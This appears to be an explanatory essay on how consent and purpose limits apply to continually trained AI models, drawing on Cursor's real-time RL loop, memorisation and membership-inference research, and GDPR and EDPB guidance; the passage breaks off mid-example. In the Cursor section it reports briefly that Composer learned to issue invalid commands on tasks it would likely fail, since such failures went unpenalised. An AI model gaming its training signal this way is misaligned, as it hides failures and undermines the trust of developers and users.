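# Consent and purpose limits in AI systems that keep learning

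## Consent, purpose limits and models that keep learning

Consent and purpose limitation are two of the main rules on what an organisation may do with data about people. Consent is a person's agreement to a stated use of their data. Purpose limitation bars an organisation from using data in ways incompatible with the stated purposes for which it collected the data. Both rules were developed for records, such as database rows, paper files and recordings, that somebody can find, lock away or delete. When an AI model keeps learning after its release, training turns such records into a very large set of numbers, which is harder to handle. At least one company has repeated this step several times a day.

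Consent and purpose limitation often apply together, but one can apply without the other. When a patient signs a form letting a clinic use her notes for research, she gives consent and the form sets a purpose. The same clinic may hold other notes without anyone's consent because a law requires it to, and purpose limitation still restricts what it does with them. Contracts add further limits, as when a software company promises a business customer not to train on the customer's code. *Restriction* means any limit on data, whether it comes from consent, a purpose limit, a contract or a law. *Withdrawal* is a person's decision to end consent they have already given. Contextual integrity is a broader way of stating a limit. It holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the context it came from. Under those norms, a patient's doctor may hear things that her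 employer may not.

### Where a model keeps what it learns

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations. These use numbers stored in the model, called *weights*, which determine its behaviour. A large model has billions of them. In outline, a training program sets the weights by feeding the model a batch of examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, calculating which small change to each weight would reduce the difference, and making those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

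*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) divides the making of a current model into three stages. Pre-training on large amounts of web text creates a base model. A middle stage uses better text and worked-out reasoning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights according to a score for each attempt, called the reward. Most providers stop training a model when they release it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes the usual pattern as training on fixed datasets or on the work of paid labellers, with a new model every few months. A model that keeps learning instead goes through *update rounds*, cycles in which new data changes the weights of a model already in use. The saved state of the weights after a round is a *checkpoint*.

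An AI system can seem to remember without changing its weights. Many assistants store notes or documents, and when a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant ones and gives them to the model along with the question. For example, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, can have a codebase indexed. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company then computes embeddings (lists of numbers that allow a search by meaning) and may keep them in a database with the file names. Cursor's assistant Grok Bot keeps conversations until the user deletes the bot or the account, according to the company's *Privacy Policy*, and a team's administrators can have them erased automatically after 30 to 365 days.

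Every entry in such a store has an address, so someone can attach terms to it, check who is requesting it, and delete it, after which the model can no longer read it there. Weights can't be managed this way, because no block of numbers in a checkpoint corresponds to a particular conversation.

### The update step

One line describes an update round:

new weights = U(old weights, new data)

U stands for the whole training procedure. In its simplest form, U takes a batch of records and computes, for each one, the small change to every weight that would improve the model on that record. It then averages these changes and adds the average to the old weights.

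The calculation that trains a model does not include the terms of use. In a company's database, a record usually comes with metadata that lists who supplied it, when, and for which purposes. Engineers can use the metadata to decide which records go into a training round. The training code then converts the text of those records into tokens (numbers that stand for words or fragments of words), and only the tokens, with a reward where there is one, enter the calculation. The code leaves out the list of allowed purposes because it does not help the model predict the next word or earn a reward.

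The output of U has no place for the data's terms either. U returns an array of numbers of the same shape as the one it received, and the averaging has already mixed the records together. If a clinic note would raise some weight by 0.3 and a public web page would lower it by 0.1, averaging the two raises it by 0.1. Countless other pairs of records would have done the same, so nobody can work out the note's contribution from the result, let alone its terms. The next round starts from that result. A company can label the checkpoint file, but this is a separate step outside U, and somebody has to decide what to write when the data arrived under several sets of terms.

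After four rounds of training, the model's weights are U(U(U(U(w₀, D₁), D₂), D₃), D₄), where U is the update made in each round, w₀ is the starting set of weights and D₁ to D₄ are the four datasets. All four datasets are used to compute the final weights. A *trace* is any effect that a record still has on the weights or the outputs, and how long traces last has to be measured experimentally.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

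Cursor is the clearest deployed case, because its engineers have described the loop in some detail. They built it first for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with a simple scheme: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which comes to p − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to speak up only when it has better than one chance in four. (The reward in actual use is more complicated, and takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

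The mathematics behind the method holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. After each update, the reactions already collected are to an older version's suggestions, so the company has to deploy the new checkpoint, watch how users respond and train again. For Tab, each cycle took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

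*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. Software in the editor turns users' behaviour into signals. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, distils them into rewards, and uses these to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with Composer 1.5 on live users, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

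Two details matter for restrictions. First, the update changes all the weights, which every user shares, and no part of them belongs to one customer or purpose. Second, the training signal comes partly from users' reactions, so a programmer who undoes an edit contributes to the next checkpoint without writing anything she would recognise as training data.

The data that engineers leave out also shapes the model. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because they were never penalised. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Excluding users who object filters data by account rather than by the model's behaviour, but it presumably also tilts the model towards the habits of the users who remain.

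### Whose data goes in

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues do not mention privacy settings. The exclusions are in Cursor's terms, and the main one is a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor does not train on the customer's data when the setting is on, but when it is off the company may store codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets and train its models on them. Cursor's privacy policy has the opposite default. Under that policy, the company does not train on what users type or receive unless a security review has flagged it, the user has reported it, or the user has explicitly agreed. The two documents are consistent if switching Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement.

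Cursor's *Privacy and data* is unclear about who has Privacy Mode on by default. One passage says the default covers all team members, and another says it covers Enterprise teams. Grok Bot has its own data flows, so the editor's Privacy Mode does not determine how data is handled there, although the company promises never to train on content from a connected Google account. To keep all these promises, Cursor needs to know the user's setting, the type of plan, the product and the origin of each piece of text before the update step.

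All of these exclusions apply before data enters training. For data already used, the privacy policy lets users withdraw consent, but withdrawal "does not affect the lawfulness of prior processing", and the policy includes no commitment to remove anything from the weights. At the pace the engineers describe, a programmer who leaves Privacy Mode off from Monday noon to Friday noon could have contributed to about nineteen checkpoints.

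Data can also go into models that its suppliers never used. In July 2026 Cursor announced a model that it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and the model was meant for finance and legal work as well as programming. Cursor (2026) did not announce the completion of its sale to SpaceX until 14 August. In its listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service, Cursor states that it may use data to improve its product when Privacy Mode is off, "but never for third-party training". The listing does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether the term covers a partner in joint training. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers at Cursor came upon a potential problem in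 the weeks before Grok Bot's launch in August, but nothing published shows a breach.

The Grok 4.5 announcement also describes a small accident that illustrates the difficulty. A snapshot of Cursor's own codebase was accidentally included in the training data and gave the model an advantage on one of the company's tests. Cursor says it has removed the snapshot from the data "for future models", but it released this model as trained and says the exact impact on it is unclear.

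Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, that the editor is now called Grok Build. Cursor's current product page, *Composer*, still offers Composer 2.5 and still links to the account of real-time training, but does not confirm that the five-hour cycle continues.

In some research systems from 2025 and 2026, a model generates its own training examples and then learns from them. In others, an agent learns from each task it performs after deployment and stores past episodes in a buffer that later updates reuse. A single record can therefore affect the weights through several updates, and a company that honours a withdrawal of consent also has to delete that person's records from the buffer.

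### A running example

A company might run one model for customer support, medical research and advertising, and update it four times, each time with data that has its own terms.

| Round | New data | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public text | Support, research, advertising |
| 2 | Support chats | Support, research |
| 3 | Clinic notes | Research |
| 4 | Call transcripts | Support |

After round 4, a patient whose notes were in round 3 withdraws her consent. All four datasets have shaped the company's current checkpoint, and no purpose appears in all four rows.

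### Four meanings of survival

Does the research-only restriction on the clinic notes survive in checkpoint 4? People who answer yes can mean very different things by it.

They may mean that the model still carries the *label*. Metadata on the checkpoint records that clinic notes went in and that research was their only allowed purpose, and the company copies this record forward at every round. This takes little effort, and an auditor would need the record. But a label alone doesn't stop a support team from using a correctly labelled model for its own work.

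A far stricter reading requires that the notes have no *influence* on what the model does outside research, or an influence no larger than a stated bound. To test this, one can remove the clinic notes from D₃, rerun rounds 3 and 4, and compare the new model with the old one on support questions. If both models give each possible answer with the same probability, the notes have no influence on those questions. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because training on the clinic notes changed the same weights that now produce the support answers.

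Most patients probably care first about the *audience*, meaning whether the content reaches the wrong people. A support customer should not be able to get somebody's diagnosis out of the model, whether by accident or on purpose. The company might prevent this by filtering the outputs while the notes still shape the model's vocabulary and its guesses about illness. A restriction can therefore limit the audience without limiting the notes' influence. But if the notes have no influence at all on support answers, those answers cannot reveal them.

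Finally, survival may mean that the company uses the model only for allowed purposes. This requires no change to the weights, but it depends heavily on the people who run the model. Someone must also decide whether each dataset's terms apply to the whole checkpoint or only to the data. If they apply to the whole checkpoint, the company may not use checkpoint 4 for any purpose. If they apply only to the data, the company may use the checkpoint for advertising, even though it was trained on clinic notes.

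How much work the patient's withdrawal creates for the company depends on which of these it has promised. For the label, it edits an entry. For use, it drops her notes from its research files and from future rounds, and must also make the harder decision of whether to delete checkpoint 4. For the audience, it must make sure that nobody, now including the researchers, can extract her notes from the model. For influence, it must produce the model that would have existed without her, or something close to it. It can do this by rerunning the last two rounds only if it kept checkpoint 2, the other patients' notes and the call transcripts.

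## What a record leaves in a model after later training

Suppose the company in the running example does nothing about the patient's notes and keeps training. Rounds 5, 6 and 7 add new chats and transcripts, and each round changes the weights that the notes helped to set. How much of the notes remains after round 7 depends on what one looks for.

A patient's record can leave memorised content, statistical influence and general ability in a model. Content is *memorised* if the model has stored it closely enough for someone to reproduce or recognise it, for example by typing the patient's name and getting her diagnosis. Statistical influence is fainter and much more common. Her notes make some outputs slightly more or less likely, although nobody could rebuild a sentence from the difference. General ability is what the model learned from her notes together with thousands of similar ones, such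 as how doctors abbreviate drug names, and it would be almost the same without her notes. Later training can erase memorised content and leave the ability intact, which most companies would want.

### A model with one weight

In a hypothetical model with a single weight, each update sets that weight to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the new record. The new record then makes up 0.1 of the weight. Each later update multiplies that share by 0.9, so after k more updates it is 0.1 × 0.9^k. After 20 more updates the share is about 0.012, roughly an eighth of what it was, and it never reaches zero. At one update every five hours, the pace Cursor's engineers described, 20 updates take a little over four days.

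Even when a record's remaining share is small, whether someone can recover the record depends on which weights they have. Someone who sees only the latest weight cannot, because 20 later records of unknown size have moved it since. But someone who kept the weights from just before and just after the record went in can calculate it exactly, regardless of later training, as 10 times the newer weight minus 9 times the older one.

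Real training also departs from this steady decay, usually by slowing it. Many companies store old data and replay it in later rounds. If the same record returns at every tenth update, its share stops declining and cycles between about 0.06 and 0.15. Copies of a text that arrive from different sources have a similar effect. Decay can also stop when the model trains on its own output. If the output that serves as the new record equals the current weight w, the update gives 0.9w + 0.1w = w, and nothing fades.

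### How fast traces fade in a real network

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the decay in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI had published the model along with the exact order of its training data. The researchers re-ran a late stage of its training, 50 billion tokens long, and added new documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The official run, which otherwise used the same data, served as the baseline without the added documents.

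For documents new to the model, a single exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average, relative to the partner left out. The effect faded to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These three percentages are upper bounds, because the researchers had a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates and so missed the true peak. The fraction lost per update also fell over time, whereas it is constant in the one-weight model, probably because the training updates shrank towards zero over the stage.

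Documents inserted early had a larger initial effect on the model than those inserted late, but they lost about four-fifths of it, while the late ones kept most of theirs. At the end the two groups were about equally visible, so testing only the final model would have suggested that these effects don't fade.

Other kinds of training removed much less. After Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, with 32 copies of a paper having about 31 times the effect of one.

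### What replay keeps

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues, 2025) studies replay in small image classifiers. It uses Vitaly Feldman's definition of an image's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model labels the image correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. A score near 1 means that the model gets the image right only because it trained on it, and such images are usually odd or mislabelled. The researchers estimated the scores by training many networks on random halves of the data, then followed the images that scored above 0.25 while a network learned 100 classes of object in ten successive tasks.

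With a buffer of 500 stored images, accuracy on the memorised images dropped sharply within two further tasks. With all the old data available for replay, it stayed high to the end. A method that stored no old images also quickly lost accuracy on the memorised ones, though it did not fall to zero at once. Kozal and colleagues suggest that some trace of the memorised data remained, but their own follow-up gives reason to doubt this. The memorisation scores came from ordinary training on all the classes together, and features that the network had learned from other tasks were enough to classify many of the supposedly memorised images, so the remaining accuracy may have come from general ability.

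The replay result is firmer. In these experiments, a small buffer worked best when it held typical images, but hard, atypical ones became more useful as the buffer grew. A company with plenty of storage therefore has some reason to keep the records of patients with rare diseases, which would otherwise be among the first that the model forgets.

### Content that comes back

A record that nobody can extract today may become extractable later. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, on encyclopedia text containing real email addresses that each appeared exactly once. After each tenth of the training run, they gave the checkpoint 25,000 prompts and noted which addresses appeared in its answers.

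Some addresses used in training did not appear at the next checkpoint but appeared at a later one. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the cases in their settings. Later training text that shared fragments with an address, such as the same first name, triggered it. When the researchers deleted the overlapping text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 such addresses stopped appearing. Overlapping text could also bring back addresses that an earlier checkpoint had produced and a later one had not.

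Borkar and colleagues then trained ten models on growing sets of addresses. The addresses already in the smaller sets usually became easier to extract as others were added, and in one case the team could extract more than seven times as many. When the team removed every address it had extracted and trained again from the original model, the same prompts produced new addresses. This stopped only after four rounds of removal. Models retrained on unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so chance does not explain the result. In the running example, deleting one patient's notes and retraining could make another patient's notes easier to extract.

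These models are small, the strings are short, and the rates are low. But *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. Further training raised the recovery of personal details from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned them, but did not raise it in a matched model that had never seen them.

### Data written by earlier checkpoints

Companies also train new models on text that older models wrote. This text may not contain any original record, in which case a filter that looks for the patient's name will find nothing. The evidence conflicts on whether any trace of the record still reaches the new model.

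The best-known result concerns traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and others (2025) told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and was strongest when that set was of moderate size. It vanished when training changed all the weights, as Cursor's loop does. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers about animals before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 13%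 when there were none. The researchers could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and others had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish how its customer training works. The teacher got its obsession from a prompt, so none of this shows a person's record passing from one model to another.

Studies of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs, address that question more directly. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports 1,955 examples that the teacher had memorised but an ordinarily trained comparison model had not. The student memorised 18 of them, or 0.9%. Dankers and Raunak (2025) found the opposite tendency in machine translation, in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. Their students never saw the original training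 data directly, yet reproduced it more often than models of the same size that had trained on it, by 3.4% on one measure and 57% on another.

The form of the teacher's output also matters. A teacher can supply just its answer, or it can supply soft labels, which are the probabilities it assigns to every possible answer. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained students on soft labels for part of a random dataset, which had no pattern to learn, and tested them on the rest. The students recovered some of what the teacher had memorised about examples they had never seen, and in some settings all of it. So a company that deletes the clinic notes but keeps soft labels from an old checkpoint cannot assume that the notes' contents are gone.

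### Does ordinary forgetting solve the problem?

A company might argue that traces of a record fade with later training, so it need only wait. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, some up to 256 times. When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorisation of them on the researchers' tests. A larger training set also weakened memorisation of the same texts. The researchers recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger training set and placing it early in training.

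The advice suits a model that a company trains once and then releases. If the company releases a checkpoint after every training round, no early position is safe, because each record is among the newest data in some version that people are using. Wei and colleagues found that late data is the most exposed, with insertions confined to the last quarter of the run easier to extract than the same insertions spread throughout. They also found that larger models memorise after fewer repetitions, which is a concern because the industry now builds models much larger than the ones they tested, which had 1 and 8 billion weights.

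Later training weakens the traces of a record only in the newest checkpoint. In a saved checkpoint from round 3, the traces of the clinic notes are as strong as on the day the company made it. A company that keeps old versions for comparison or for customers who depend on them keeps the traces too.

A failed extraction also does not show that the influence has ended. *Hubble* points out that its tests set only a lower bound on what the model has stored, and the OLMo experiment still detected a trace on average long after most of it had faded. Forgetting therefore helps if the company has promised to keep the notes from the wrong audience, though replay or related new data can undo it. It does not fulfill a promise of no influence, and it does not limit the purposes for which the company uses the model. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove data deliberately, aims to do more, but later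 training can undo that as well.

### Telling when a record came and went

A series of checkpoints can reveal more than any single one. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could work out when a record was in the training set. Those dates can be sensitive. If someone's questions about an illness were in the training data from March to June, the dates suggest when that person was ill.

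The researchers updated three small language models 80 times and three image models 60 times. Each update added some records and actively removed others. The outsider could see only how confident each version was about a given record. A separate program, trained on the behaviour of the outsider's own models, used that series of confidence values to estimate when the record was added and when it was removed.

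Fu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of positive calls that are right with the share of true cases found; 100% is perfect. Scores for deciding whether a record was in the training set at a particular update ranged from 84% to 91% for the language models and from 71% to 80% for the image models. Scores for recovering whole periods of membership were lower, at 69% to 84% for the language models and 64% to 71% for the image models. On two larger Llama models, the method scored 84% to 95% for single updates. But it needs frequent observation. On one language model, the score fell from 90% with every version available to 73% with half of them and 48% with a quarter.

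The researchers also tried three defences. The provider can return only the model's predicted label, without its confidence. It can use dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. It can also train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result. The table gives the F1 score for single updates and the model's accuracy on new data, both in per cent.

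| Defence | Language model: F1 | Language model: accuracy | Image model: F1 | Image model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 43 | 78 | 72 |
| Label only | 88 | 43 | 76 | 72 |
| Dropout of 50% | 58 | 41 | 61 | 72 |
| Differential privacy, looser | 36 | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| Differential privacy, stricter | 17 | 38 | 26 | 41 |

Hiding the model's confidence scores doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it gives little protection. Differential privacy protects best, but at the stricter setting the image model loses over 40% of its accuracy. Dropout seems to offer the best balance of protection and accuracy, and Fu and colleagues favour it, but it provides no formal privacy guarantee.

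Some features of the design probably make the method look better than it is. The undefended language model in the table scored 99% on its training data and 43% on new data, and a gap that wide makes training records easy to recognise. An "exit" in this study means that the researchers deliberately removed a record by training the model against it, so the results do not show that anyone can date a record's gradual fading. Every record in the evaluation had been in the training set at some point, so the scores measure how well the method dates a record that the company used, but not how often it would wrongly indicate that a company had used a record.

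### What an outside auditor can prove

An outsider usually cannot prove whether a particular patient's notes were used to train a model. Banaei and colleagues gave their test an advantage that no outsider has, a twin model trained on the same data without the inserted documents. Even so, with one threshold for all documents and a 1% false positive rate, it detected 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the training data. At those rates, if one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false positives. The test detected 52% of short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site when the researchers set a separate threshold for them. It also detected 79% of papers that appeared eight times in the training data, though that figure is based on about a hundred pairs.

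Proving that a collection was used in training is far easier than proving it for a single document. With the twin model, a test on 13 matched pairs of documents had an 80% chance of detecting that one side had been in training. With only the published checkpoint from before the stage began, the test needed 87 pairs. A clinic with several hundred notes might therefore be able to show that a company had trained on them, but only if it also held comparable notes that the company certainly never had. This condition is strict because training on some documents also raises the probability the model assigns to similar ones. In the OLMo experiment, arXiv papers that were not inserted gained more probability from the other papers in training than an inserted paper gained from its own inclusion. A test comparing 13 of these unused papers with unused posts from the question-and-answer site wrongly identified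 the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

An auditor who has the company's cooperation can plant a test record in the training data. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) analyses a model that is just a running average of all its data. Later data dilutes a single record's effect on the latest average, but comparing the averages from immediately before and after the record's arrival isolates the batch that contained it, as in the one-weight example. The strength of the evidence then depends on the size of the batch and how unusual the record is, and the number of later rounds makes no difference. So the auditor inserts an unusual record in a chosen round, compares the checkpoints on either side, and repeats the trial many times with and without the record. The error rates in detecting the record give a minimum figure for how much the training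 process leaks. With some simplifying assumptions, Michel and colleagues extended the method to trained classifiers and got tighter audits than from the final model alone.

Such an audit measures the process and cannot show whether a real patient's notes were used in training. No test of this kind can certify that a model is free of a record, because a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak. A positive result shows at most that the company trained on the data. To find out whether it was allowed to, the auditor needs the consent forms and contracts.

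## Whether a purpose limit on data also binds the model

Consent forms and contracts set terms for data, but a company that trains on the data ends up with something different, a model. Somebody who thinks the terms bind the model as well might argue like this:

1. Patients gave their clinic notes for research.
2. Training on the notes is a use of them.
3. The model derives from the notes.
4. So the company may use the model only for research, or for purposes compatible with research.

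The conclusion also assumes that a limit on data applies to anything derived from it, which is false as a general rule. If researchers use the notes to calculate the average age at which a disease begins, and publish it, hardly anyone would say the limit bars an insurer from using the figure. But the limit plainly still covers a translation of a single note. A model lies somewhere between the average and the translation, and most of the legal dispute is about where.

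The stated premises are stronger, though still open to doubt. Patients who signed a form gave their notes for a purpose. But nobody asked the people who wrote the public text in round 1 what it was for, so the purposes listed for it in the running example are the company's own judgement. In Europe, it is hard to deny that training is a use, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers any operation on such data. The model derives from the notes in the sense that the update step took them as input, even if a single note changed the weights very little.

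### What makes a use "for" a purpose

Checking a purpose limit requires a way to tell what an action is for. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gives a precise definition, under which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose, even if it doesn't help achieve it. For example, a doctor who sends an X-ray to a specialist does so for treatment even if the specialist learns nothing from it.

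To make this exact, they use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward that measures how well the outcome serves one purpose. A plan is best if it maximizes the expected total reward. The definition also excludes any action that serves the purpose no better than doing nothing.

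An auditor can then compare a log of an organisation's actions with the best plans for the permitted purpose. If the log fits none of those plans, the organisation was pursuing something else or planning badly. If it fits one, the audit is inconclusive, because the same actions may also suit a forbidden purpose.

Suppose the company in the running example can use the clinic notes to train either a separate research model, worth 10 points to research, or the shared model, worth 9. If its only aim were research, it would train the separate model, so if the log shows that it trained the shared one, it must have had another aim. If both models are worth 10, the company could choose either for research alone, and the training log can't show whether it had another aim. Connecting the finished model to the support desk is easier to judge because it earns no research points, so it can't be part of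 a research plan, whatever the training was for.

On this definition, purposes belong to actions such as training and deployment, not to a checkpoint itself. Whether connecting the model to the support desk also uses the *notes* still depends on the missing premise.

The definition is hard to apply to general-purpose training because it requires someone to specify the reward. For research on one disease, a company can say roughly what success would be. For a general-purpose model, success means doing well on any task a customer may bring, and almost every text helps with some task. Almost every record would then belong to a best plan for achieving that success, so hardly any training log could fail the audit. The company also can't list the purposes in advance, because customers choose them after training.

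Continuous training adds a difficulty, because one action can belong to two plans at once. When Cursor's editor shows a programmer a suggestion, it both helps her and produces the reaction that trains the next checkpoint. A narrow stated purpose would help. If Cursor had collected its users' reactions only to improve code suggestions, a plan for that purpose would be unlikely to have included training Grok 4.5 for finance and legal work. But the purpose in Cursor's terms is the broader one of training its models.

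### Reuse under the GDPR

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, but it allows new uses that are compatible with those purposes. Under Article 6(4), a company deciding whether a new purpose is compatible must consider its link to the old one, the context in which the company collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The company can skip this test if people consent to the new purpose or a law provides for it.

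Using the clinic notes to improve customer support would almost certainly fail the GDPR's compatibility test. The link between medical research and customer support is weak, the patients spoke to their doctors in confidence, health data gets extra protection, and a leak could seriously harm the patients. Safeguards are the only factor the company can improve.

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. This could change the running example, in which no purpose appears in all four rows. The call transcripts came with permission for support only, but if that is an ordinary purpose limit under the GDPR, the company could probably use them for genuine scientific research too. Research would then be the one permitted purpose for checkpoint 4. If the limit comes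 from a contract, or from consent to support alone, the company cannot rely on this rule.

### Development and deployment as separate purposes

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, applies a similar rule and has said more about how to separate one purpose from another. Its *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* says that a developer that reuses personal data for training must assess whether training is compatible with the original reason for collecting it. It treats developing a model and building an application on it as separate purposes, whether or not anyone fine-tunes the model in between. Building a dataset by scraping the web may be another, earlier purpose. Permission to train a model therefore doesn't cover every application built on it.

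The ICO consulted on this view in February 2024 and received 46 responses. Of the 16 that came through its survey, 12 agreed with the overall analysis. Respondents disagreed mostly about how specific a purpose has to be. Developers and some law firms argued that developers cannot be explicit about the purpose at the training stage, because later uses are open-ended. Many civil society and creative industry respondents argued that "developing a model" is too broad to count as a purpose. Most respondents thought fine-tuning would meet the requirement more easily, since its purpose is more specific and it takes less data.

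Technology trade bodies objected that a rigid line between development and deployment could stifle innovation, because the two are cyclical in practice, for example when a model learns continuously. The ICO kept its position and promised to consider adding examples to its guidance, but its response does not address continuous learning.

Development and deployment remain different actions even when they alternate in a five-hour loop, and a company can perform one without the other. When a programmer has Privacy Mode on in Cursor, for example, the model answers her but her data stays out of the next update. The loop does require more checking, because each round can bring in data with new terms. An application that was compatible with the terms of all the data in one checkpoint may be incompatible with some of the terms in the next. A company would presumably have to assess each stream of data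 before connecting it to the loop, since nobody can do a careful assessment every five hours.

The newest EU guidance on training covers only part of this. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* as a draft for consultation. The guidelines confirm that a company must comply with purpose limitation when it scrapes personal data from the web, and recommend precise collection criteria and filters so that it gathers only what the purpose requires. They cover only data scraped from outside the organisation, though the GDPR still applies to an organisation's own data. In the running example, they could help with the public text, but not with the support chats or the call transcripts. They also don't cover a loop that learns from a product's own users.

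### When the weights count as personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so its purpose limit binds a model trained on such data only if the model still contains personal data. Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, comes closest to settling whether a model does. The EDPB rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous because its weights are just numbers, and told authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

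The Opinion treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. An authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A model that keeps learning has to be assessed for anonymity more than once. Borkar and colleagues found email addresses that became extractable only after further training, so a finding that checkpoint 3 is anonymous does not carry over to checkpoint 4. The test also covers only what someone can extract from the model. If a model passes, the GDPR's purpose limit no longer applies to its weights, even if the notes still influence its answers.

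The Opinion also deals with models whose developers had no legal right to train on the data.

| State of the model | Who deploys it | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Still contains personal data | The developer | Authorities decide case by case, partly on whether development and deployment are separate purposes |
| Still contains personal data | Another company | That company must make an appropriate check of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully |
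| Anonymous before deployment | Either | Running the model falls outside the GDPR, and the unlawful training does not affect it |

Separating development from deployment, as in the first row, stops a company from treating permission to train as permission to deploy. But it also lets the company argue that a fault in the training does not make the deployment unlawful, because deployment is a separate activity with its own justification. The last row gives a company that has broken the rules a reason to make its model anonymous afterwards, although authorities can still punish the original breach and may order the company to delete the model. The GDPR still applies to personal data that users type into an anonymous model.

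The Opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test in Article 6(4), so it doesn't settle whether a company that lawfully trained a model for one purpose may later use it for another.

In November 2025, two courts reached different answers to a related question under copyright law. In a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics. In London, the High Court decided that Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, since its weights neither stored nor reproduced them. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when issued, and in December 2025 the High Court allowed Getty to appeal on this point. The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had recognisable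 lyrics in front of it. Both courts looked for stored content, much as the EDPB does, and would not have accepted mere influence on the weights as enough, though neither ruling concerns purpose limits.

### Attaching the limit to the model

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap that anonymity leaves. They imagine psychiatric patients at a university hospital who volunteer voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model to predict depression or anxiety from speech, and they make both the data from the recordings and the model effectively anonymous. An insurance company then obtains the model and runs it on calls to its hotline.

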